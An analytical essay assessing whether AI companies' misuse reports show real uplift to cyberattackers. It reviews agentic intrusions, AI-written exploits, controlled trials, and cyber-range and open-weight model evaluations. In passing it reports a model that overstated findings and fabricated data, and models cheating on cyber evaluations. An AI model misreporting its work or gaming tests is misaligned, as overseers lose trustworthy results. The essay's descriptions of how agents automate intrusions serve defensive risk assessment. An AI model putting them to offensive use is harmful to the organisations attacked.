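# Do AI company misuse reports show real uplift to attackers?

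## What uplift means and what a misuse report can see

AI companies publish misuse reports about people they have caught using their models for cyberattacks, fraud or covert propaganda. The companies have disagreed about how much the models helped. Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters that the company's October 2025 cases amounted to "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. A month later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called one Chinese state-sponsored operation "a fundamental shift" in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Google has since moved towards that view, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

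### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it. The outcome might be break-ins, money stolen or people persuaded, as long as both cases use the same measure. Investigators can sometimes observe what an attacker achieved with AI, but they can only estimate what that attacker would have achieved without it, so every statement about uplift depends on an estimate.

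That missing half is the counterfactual, which has to be the attacker's best alternative, because people who want to steal money rarely give up when one tool is unavailable. They use a search engine, buy ready-made software, hire someone or switch to another model. If a fraudster who got a fluent Japanese email from ChatGPT could have paid a translator a few dollars for the same thing, the model saved the fraudster a few dollars and some waiting. Comparing the email with no email would attribute the whole fraud to the model.

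OpenAI does state a counterfactual in some of its cases. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports no evidence of novel capabilities that a Russian-speaking malware developer "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". This claim addresses what the developer could have obtained, but not how many weeks it would have taken to gather the same material or whether the developer would have bothered.

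Researchers do not share one definition either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK government's AI institute ties the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. When OpenAI has used the term, it has meant changes in performance from one version of a model to the next.

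Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and the company judges it by speed, scale and depth. The definition matches the subtraction above. The three criteria fit the definition less well, because they describe how an operation ran. An investigator can record all three and still not know what the same people would have managed without AI.

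### Four kinds of help

AI can make the same work faster or cheaper, which is an efficiency gain. It can increase scale, so that one person can handle dozens of victims at once. It can lower the skill an attack requires, so that people who would otherwise have needed an expert can carry it out themselves. Or it can supply a new capability, which lets the attacker do something they could not have done without AI.

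The last two overlap. A beginner might break into a company with the help of an agent, which is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. The break-in is new for the beginner but not for professional attackers. Whether it counts as a new capability depends on whether the beginner could have hired somebody or bought a kit that did the job. When a company writes that it found no novel techniques, it usually means techniques that would be new to professionals. Anthropic could therefore write, without contradiction, in the same September 2026 report that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique and that lone operators were running campaigns that used to need teams.

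AI help can be incremental for each attempt and still provide real uplift when measured by the total harm to victims. In an invented example, suppose an attacker has 100 hours. Without AI, each target takes 20 hours and 10% of attempts succeed, so the attacker can make five attempts and expect 0.5 successes. With AI, each target takes 2 hours. The work is a little sloppier and only 8% of attempts succeed, but the attacker can make 50 attempts and expect 4 successes. Nothing new has become possible, but if each success does the same damage, the expected harm is eight times as large.

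An "efficiency gain" can also come with almost no uplift. If AI had cut the time per target only from 20 hours to 18, with the success rate unchanged, expected successes would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.56. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that attackers became more efficient unless they also know the size of the gain.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the company bans this attacker, who moves to a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker monitoring its use. Each target now takes 4 hours, the success rate stays at 8%, and the attacker can expect 2 successes from 25 attempts. The company's model therefore adds 3.5 expected successes compared with using no AI (4 minus 0.5), but only 2 compared with using the open-weight model (4 minus 2). The larger figure is relevant to whether AI has made attacks worse, and the smaller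 one to what a ban achieves.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same logic on a larger scale. They model expected yearly harm from a type of attack with four factors:

*harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

In the invented case, attempts rise tenfold and the chance of success falls to four fifths of what it was, so successful attacks rise eightfold. If easier attacks also doubled the number of attackers, total harm would be sixteen times as large. Murray and colleagues call more attacks "volume uplift", a better chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to go after larger or better defended victims "target uplift". In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised estimated harm above a baseline with little or no AI, and no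 single factor accounted for most of the rise. The inputs were judgments by experts and by language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, so their breakdown of uplift is more useful than their totals.

The result in the invented case depends heavily on the assumption that time spent attacking is what limits the attacker. Suppose that turning each success into money takes another 40 hours, with or without AI. Then the same 100 hours yield about 0.42 successes without AI and about 1.5 with it, so the gain falls from eightfold to less than fourfold. This worry is realistic, since Anthropic found that people in its 2026 cases still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled making money from stolen data.

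### How a misuse report comes about

A misuse report begins with detection on the company's own service. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic identified 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards flagged some, and investigators found others. Outsiders also help, as when Anthropic began investigating a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

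Misuse is hard to detect because much of it looks like ordinary use. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could come from an attacker or from anyone else. Its investigators therefore look for patterns in an account's behaviour over time and try to link accounts to each other and to a known threat actor, meaning a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks, fraud or covert influence. The company then bans the accounts, usually shares technical traces with other firms or governments, and finally decides which cases to publish.

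The company has a record of requests and outputs. How much that record shows about the result depends on how the attacker used the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for pieces of code uses them elsewhere. In the case of the malware developer, OpenAI wrote that its models had not run any of the attacker's tools and that it could not verify anything off its platform. An agent that carries out an intrusion itself leaves a much fuller record, because its commands and the responses from the victim's computers pass through the company's service.

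This may explain part of the gap between the companies. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agentic programming, and Anthropic's 2026 cases include counts of victims and stolen records. OpenAI's 2025 cases mostly show people asking for help with code and text. The attackers in Anthropic's cases may have got more from AI, or Anthropic may have been better placed to watch them. The published cases do not separate the two explanations.

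Anthropic can no longer directly observe an influence operation, a covert or deceptive effort to shape public opinion, once the material is posted on social media. It then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms.

### What stays out of view

Because results are often missing, a company may measure something else. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that working malware with no known victim would still register. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it makes the score a poor measure of uplift, and they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33%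 in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they add that better detection may explain part of the rise.

AI companies also cannot directly see what attackers do with rival models. OpenAI caught a group of Chinese-language accounts researching how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they ended up using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The company's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two Chinese propaganda operations that had used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy. OpenAI could not determine why the operators had chosen an American model, given that an earlier Chinese strategy it had seen favoured open-weight models run locally.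 Without knowing why, we cannot say what the operators would have lost by not using ChatGPT.

The largest gap in misuse reports is the attacker's earlier performance. A company usually notices an account only after its owner has started using the model, and it has no record of how many victims that person had the year before. Anthropic wrote that several of the 2026 campaigns it reported would have required many skilled operators "even just a year ago". Its investigators are well placed to judge this and may well be right, but this is a judgment about attackers in general, not a measurement of these attackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that better workplace performance alongside AI use does not establish that AI caused the improvement, since people who adopt AI may differ from those who do not.

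Google has a somewhat wider view than the other two. According to its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), its threat intelligence group draws on misuse of Google's own Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's investigators can find traces of an attack whichever model the attacker used, but they still can't see what the attacker would have achieved without a model.

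### Which cases get published, and which way the bias runs

Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are also a subset. The researchers kept the accounts with enough detail to map onto a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which probably favours people who used the model heavily. OpenAI had reported just over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025. The mix of cases also changes from one report to the next. The contents list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers mainly scams and covert influence operations and has no heading for network intrusion, but that isn't evidence that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT that winter.

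Companies also publish some totals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) noted that Anthropic had a page with the number of accounts it had banned, separate from its report on individual cases. These two sources can't be combined to calculate the average harm from misuse, because the ban count doesn't measure harm and the report covers only a handful of cases out of an unknown total.

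In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the advisory firm Forrester calls AI companies' misuse reports marketing, designed to show customers that the company detected and stopped the abuse. Forrester still urges security teams to read them, because only the model providers can see this activity. That seems right, because a commercial motive to look vigilant is a reason to doubt a report's emphasis but a much weaker reason to doubt that the events took place.

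The striking cases in misuse reports overstate what the average misuser gets from a model. But the reports can also understate uplift, because they leave out everyone the company failed to catch, and those people may be more careful. Anthropic described a month-long hacking campaign that ran entirely on access stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record at any company. A ban can also stop an operation early, so the observed harm is smaller than the harm it could have done. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether the overstatement or the understatement is larger.

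People who have read the same reports hold three different views. OpenAI's view in 2025 was that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar work faster. A second view is that the uplift is already substantial. Google's chief analyst John Hultquist leaned that way in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that threat actors' operations "have benefited". A third view is that the reports cannot settle the question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) notes that a significant gap in understanding remained despite the industry's reporting, and turns to an experiment with human participants.

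## What the companies reported about cyberattacks

In early 2025 the AI companies mostly described attackers who asked a chatbot for help and then carried out the attack themselves. By the end of 2026 Anthropic and Google were both describing AI agents that broke into computers with little human direction. OpenAI appears to have last published an assessment of cyberattacks in October 2025.

### 2025: the same work, faster

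In January 2025 Google reported that attackers who used its Gemini models were becoming more productive but had not yet developed new capabilities. In October, besides the Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI described Korean-language operators who were working on malware and phishing emails, and a Chinese-language group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given any of them new offensive capabilities.

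The details of the Chinese-language case make this plausible. The operators wanted polite emails in several languages and help debugging their tools. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated, and their phishing emails had implausible contact details in the signatures. The models refused openly malicious requests, and most of what they did provide also had innocent uses.

Michael Flossman's phrase about incremental gains is a fair summary of those cases. OpenAI does not appear to have revised that assessment, but its later reports focused on other kinds of misuse. Its February 2026 case studies were mainly about scams and covert influence, while its June report and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October covered only influence operations. The assessment therefore applies to the attackers and models of 2025, and we don't know whether OpenAI would repeat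 it today.

Google changed its assessment sooner, writing in November 2025 that attackers were "no longer using artificial intelligence just for productivity gains". It had found the first malware that uses a language model while running, for instance to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. Google described this as "still nascent". Malware with a new design does not necessarily harm more victims, so the finding was better evidence of how attackers' methods were changing than of how much they had gained.

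### The November 2025 espionage case

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion case in which a criminal used Claude to help steal data. People directed that operation throughout, but they were involved much less often in the espionage case that Anthropic reported in November.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

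People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared an attack. Once a person had approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network and decided what data to take. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

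Some security researchers were unconvinced and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as network addresses or file fingerprints. Anthropic also named no victims. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, but other defenders could not search their own networks for the same attackers or check the company's account.

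The critics also asked what the figure of 80 to 90% was based on. Anthropic cited the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the system carried out several operations per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands but much weaker evidence for the percentage, because Anthropic did not explain what it was counting. In one sequence Anthropic gave as an example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. That puts the human share of the time between about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic put the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%. Counting important decisions would probably give people a larger share than either.

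Another objection was that the attackers had relied on well-known tools. Anthropic agreed that they had used mostly open-source security software, and that the code they wrote themselves mainly connected Claude to it. A competent team could probably have attacked the same organisations without AI, especially since Anthropic considered this group well resourced and professionally coordinated. If so, Claude did not give the attackers a new capability, but it may still have saved them a lot of time on each target. Anthropic did not estimate how much.

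Anthropic also disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### 2026: Google moves towards Anthropic's view

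In February 2026 Google wrote that threat actors were "beginning to show interest" in using AI agents to develop malware and tools. In May it reported the first attack code for a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of and so has not fixed, that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The code let an attacker who had a valid user's credentials skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the code first, so the case may have had no victims.

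Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the attack code, although it did not believe the model was Gemini. Part of its evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, abundant explanations and an invented severity score. This is persuasive evidence that a model wrote the code, but less persuasive evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also said that the flaw was a logic error of a kind that models are good at noticing and conventional scanning tools are not designed to find.

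In another case, the same May report came closer to assessing what the attackers could have done without AI. A North Korean group had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and test attack code. Google judged that the resulting collection of attacks would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

By September Google had a case with a measurable outcome. A suspected criminal broke into one organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there to collect credentials from other organisations. According to ITPro, the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. The agents handled technical problems without a human operator. Google's subsidiary Mandiant traced the campaign, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

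Google was still cautious about the wider trend. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reported that the company had not seen AI carry out an attack autonomously from start to finish outside a test. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google thought the trend was developing gradually.

Two months later, Google said it had found one. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a system investigators found on an exposed server. The system compared popular web software before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched code to attack the flaw, without anyone approving the steps. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers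 AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case the company had identified of an attacker automating every step up to unauthorised access.

The server also held data taken from victims, which supports the claim that the operator broke into real organisations. But it held other attack scripts too, so the stolen data does not show how much the autonomous system achieved by itself. Skilled attackers have for many years worked backwards from patches to find the flaws they fix, so the gain here is in speed and labour. The victims are organisations that have not yet installed a patch. Riley adds that AI frameworks run without restrictions leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

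### Lone operators and small groups

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes more outcomes than the company's espionage report did. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions.

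The attackers broke into a third of the tracked targets, a much higher share than the handful out of about 30 in the 2025 espionage case. The difference isn't a good measure of progress in AI, because a small political organisation is probably easier to break into than a major technology company.

Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. It described three successful attacks, which were intrusions at an education technology company and a retailer and the theft of citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, so the number of targets is a poor guide to the number of breaches. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates but not beginners. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group's AI agents also searched security products for flaws around the clock, and one of these efforts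 produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

In other cases the main gain was speed. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Russian-speaking spies had agents monitor whether security products could detect their malware and rebuild it whenever one did. Anthropic argued that this reverses an advantage for defenders, who could previously slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools.

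Anthropic said that none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This is consistent with the list of possible zero-days, and with the activist's use of a previously undocumented flaw to enter at least four websites, because attackers can exploit a new flaw with a familiar technique.

The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what an attacker could do with unrestricted access to Fable or Mythos.

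### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show how common such attacks are. Of the companies' publications, the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues comes closest to showing a trend. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to March 2026 to 56% in the second half.

The median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques in both halves of the period, so accounts did not become more versatile. But they did less phishing and development of attack tools, and more work that only makes sense once an attacker is inside a network. Guru and colleagues see this shift as a sign that less skilled people are moving from preparation to live attacks.

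That may be right, but the banned accounts include only the people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic improved its detection of cyber misuse after the espionage case, during the second half of the study period. Suppose a third of all misusers were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and Anthropic was at first equally likely to catch any of them. If it then became about two and a half times as likely to catch a higher-risk account as a low-risk one, the higher-risk share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in the attackers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its detection changed that much. The score also measures potential harm, so it could have risen because requests became more ambitious, even if successful attacks did not increase.

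The study is more useful for checking how typical the case reports are. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. So the autonomous intrusions in Anthropic's case studies were far from typical of the people it banned, at least until March 2026.

### From AI's share of the work to uplift

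Readers can easily misread "AI did 90% of the work" as meaning that attackers became ten times as productive. The actual gain depends on how much work people would have had to do with ordinary automated tools. Suppose people do 10% of the work on each target once they have AI. If ordinary tools would have left them with 50%, AI has cut their labour to a fifth, but if those tools would have left them with only 20%, AI has halved it. A company could report the same 90% in both cases. The critics' point about well-known tools matters here because hackers automated much of their work before language models existed.

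More AI autonomy does not always mean more harm. Anthropic wrote that several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

The claim that one person did what used to require a team is also based on judgment rather than measurement. ITPro's account of the six-hour campaign likewise compares its scale and speed with those of larger groups. The claim is most convincing for software. The activist built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records, and experienced programmers have a fair idea of how long that would take by hand. The claim is harder to judge for break-ins, because lone hackers were breaching organisations long before AI.

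The companies also have reasons to overstate or understate misuse. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a Google product for defending against such attacks, while a company that describes misuse as modest protects its models from blame and stricter rules.

Outside evidence supports parts of the companies' accounts. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already been tracking the Chinese-language group that OpenAI banned, and one email address linked a ChatGPT account to phishing messages. Microsoft had described one of the Russian spies' methods two months before Anthropic did. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several of its 2026 cases, which partly answers the critics of its espionage report. Defenders can use these traces to check whether the attackers reached their networks, but the traces are much less useful for telling whether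 a person or a model was giving the commands.

The attacks on users of PaperCut, an Australian company's print management software, provide some of the best outside evidence of damage. Attackers used two flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, Riley reports, citing the security firm GreyNoise. In one case the attackers gained administrator control of the victim's network within minutes. Investigators believe that these attackers used language models to write their attack code, and defenders showed that this was feasible by using models to do the same within a day of disclosure. GreyNoise, the source of the victim count, did not supply the AI. It is still unknown how many of those organisations the attackers would have reached with code they had written themselves.

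## Independent evidence on AI help for cyberattacks

Researchers can run the comparison that the company cases lack by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. Only one sizeable randomised trial on hacking appears to be public, and its participants used 2025 chatbots. Nobody seems to have published a large trial of people working with current AI agents, so for agents we have to rely on hacking competitions, tests of models working alone and statistics about real attacks.

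### People with and without AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, commissioned the trial from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges that involved networks, operating systems and finding software flaws. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds.

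The main test was whether people could complete three attacks from start to finish. The differences between the groups were mostly too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

A statistically insignificant result does not mean that AI made no difference. If about equal numbers of people were at each skill level, each comparison had roughly 40 people on each side. The margin of error for groups that small can reach 22 points in either direction, so the trial was too small to reliably distinguish an 18-point gain from luck. The results are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable novices to carry out the harder attacks, but they leave open whether the chatbots helped moderately with easy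 ones.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Models refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured help from commercial chatbots with their safeguards on. An attacker using an unrestricted model would have avoided some of those delays.

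A study of "uplift" need not have a control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word does not specify a study's design. This matters for the 2026 competition studies because none of them assigned AI at random. They took place at capture-the-flag contests, where players attack deliberately vulnerable systems to recover hidden text.

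The largest was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis compared 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. The organiser, Hack The Box, reported that the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.9 times on medium-difficulty tasks. Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 1.7 times that of the human-only teams, though the best human team solved 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

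The AI teams had registered separately, so they may have been more experienced or more motivated than the others. Still, their advantage was smaller among the best teams, which fits the RAND trial's larger estimates for novices. If the pattern holds for criminals, AI would do more to increase the number of competent attackers than to improve the best ones.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players, mostly undergraduates, at a 24-hour university contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study cannot show how they would have done without one. After the contest, the players expected less of AI than before, and complained about faulty reasoning and code that did not work.

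The researchers also ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best of 12 combinations of model and software scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96. Tang and colleagues concluded that the players often limited the assistant's performance by giving it vague instructions and too little context. A real attacker would not know in advance which of the 12 combinations was best, but the result suggests that trials of people using chatbots can understate what the same people would get from an agent.

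The evidence on complete beginners is more limited. In Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one of the two researchers was the test subject. She was a computer science student with about six years of work experience in computing but none in hacking. She used an AI agent to attempt five challenges from an Austrian competition, and the researchers compared her results with those reported by 29 people who had tried the same competition.

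The researchers concluded that the agent made it easier to get started by giving an overview and some structure. But many of the 29 had also used AI in their work, so they were not a control group, and the researchers sensibly did not run statistical tests on a single person. The study is useful for understanding how AI might help a beginner, but it gives no estimate of how much.

Phishing is easier to study because researchers can count who clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a 2024 paper by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, tested phishing emails on 101 people. About 12% of those who got a generic phishing email clicked its link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and the same share for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself.

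AI raised the click rate by 42 percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise have sent the generic email. An attacker who would otherwise have hired an expert got no more clicks by using AI, but saved the cost of the expert. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates could easily differ from these by 20 points. A click is also only the first step towards a theft, and the results are for 2024 models.

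### Models working alone

A month after publishing the trial, RAND released *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two models from early 2026. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

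This is strong evidence that the trial's main result is out of date, although it was not itself a trial with people. Almost nobody in the trial completed the harder attacks, even with eight hours and a chatbot. A novice who could install the agent and leave it running should now do much better. The cost and time figures may be slightly too low, because in one instance a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target.

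The trial was soon out of date because the models were improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this improvement by estimating how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finding the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have nearly quadrupled between August 2025, when the trial's newest chatbots came out, and May 2026, when RAND published the results.

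Two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than the trend predicted. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar pace with the help of ten professional security experts. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Short tasks are only parts of an attack, so AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One represents a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, where no model had completed an attack before.

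By the summer, the best models were completing the company attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded once in 10 attempts.

These ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. Nobody is defending the system, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also make sure there is a route to the goal, which a real network might not have.

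It is hard to say how much these differences matter. Some of the experts behind the estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* thought that AI would add little once an attacker was inside a network, because success then depends mostly on how well the victim has set up its defences. They also noted that trial and error can alert defenders. Others replied that most small and medium-sized companies have terrible defences. AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if given initial access. The companies' reports of agents breaking into real organisations suggest that enough networks are weak for this ability to matter.

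The scores can also misrepresent what the models can do. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the results suggest. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect hacking skill. But a cap on how much computing a model may use makes the scores too low. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising this cap tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, without requiring any technical sophistication from the person running the model. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for more computing.

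Reliability matters less to attackers than to most users. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a security researcher who ran an OpenAI model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system. The model identified a previously unknown flaw in 8 of the runs. Someone looking for a flaw needs to find it only once, so that success rate can be enough if checking the other 92 answers takes little effort.

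Tests of models working alone measure what an attacker could get from a model, but not what the attacker could have done without it, and uplift is the difference between the two. Suppose an agent completes the 20-hour attack. A professional who could have done it unaided saves up to 20 hours, while for a novice who had no other way in, the whole break-in is uplift. The test score is the same in both cases, and it would be the same if nobody ever used the model for a crime.

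### How long a ban limits an attacker

Banning an attacker removes only the advantage that the company's model has over the best alternative. Barry estimated this advantage for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

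Those months start at the model's release, and a ban usually comes later. Suppose a company releases its best model at the start of January and bans an attacker at the start of May. If an open-weight model catches up six and a half months after the release, the attacker can download an equivalent in mid-July, so the ban has denied them that level of ability for two and a half months.

Other estimates of the gap are similar or a little shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Anthropic competes with Zhipu,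 the developer of GLM-5.3, but its account is close to the independent estimates. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a gap of only 93 days in December, but for general ability rather than hacking.

The gap also depends on how reliable the attacker needs the model to be. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack about three months after the first closed model did, but it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the best closed models. Someone attacking hundreds of small companies might accept that rate, but a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry probably would not.

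Many attackers would lose less than these figures suggest, because they were not using the best model. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used the company's less capable models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. A full-length run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

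Bans still have some value. A banned attacker has to move their tools to another model, which takes time, and stays about half a year behind the companies' newest models. That half year is most useful if defenders use the newer models to find and fix flaws.

### Attacks in the real world

If AI gives attackers substantial uplift, the number of victims or the damage done should eventually increase. But those numbers also change for other reasons, as does the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, which AI should shorten. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Mandiant reported that this time fell from an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023.

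Most of that fall cannot be due to language models. The average had already halved by about the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Happe and Cito note that the research tools of 2023 still struggled with complex attacks. If the time has shortened again since then, some of the change may be part of the older trend.

There is better evidence that AI could now shorten it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, so it does not show how many criminals are doing the same.

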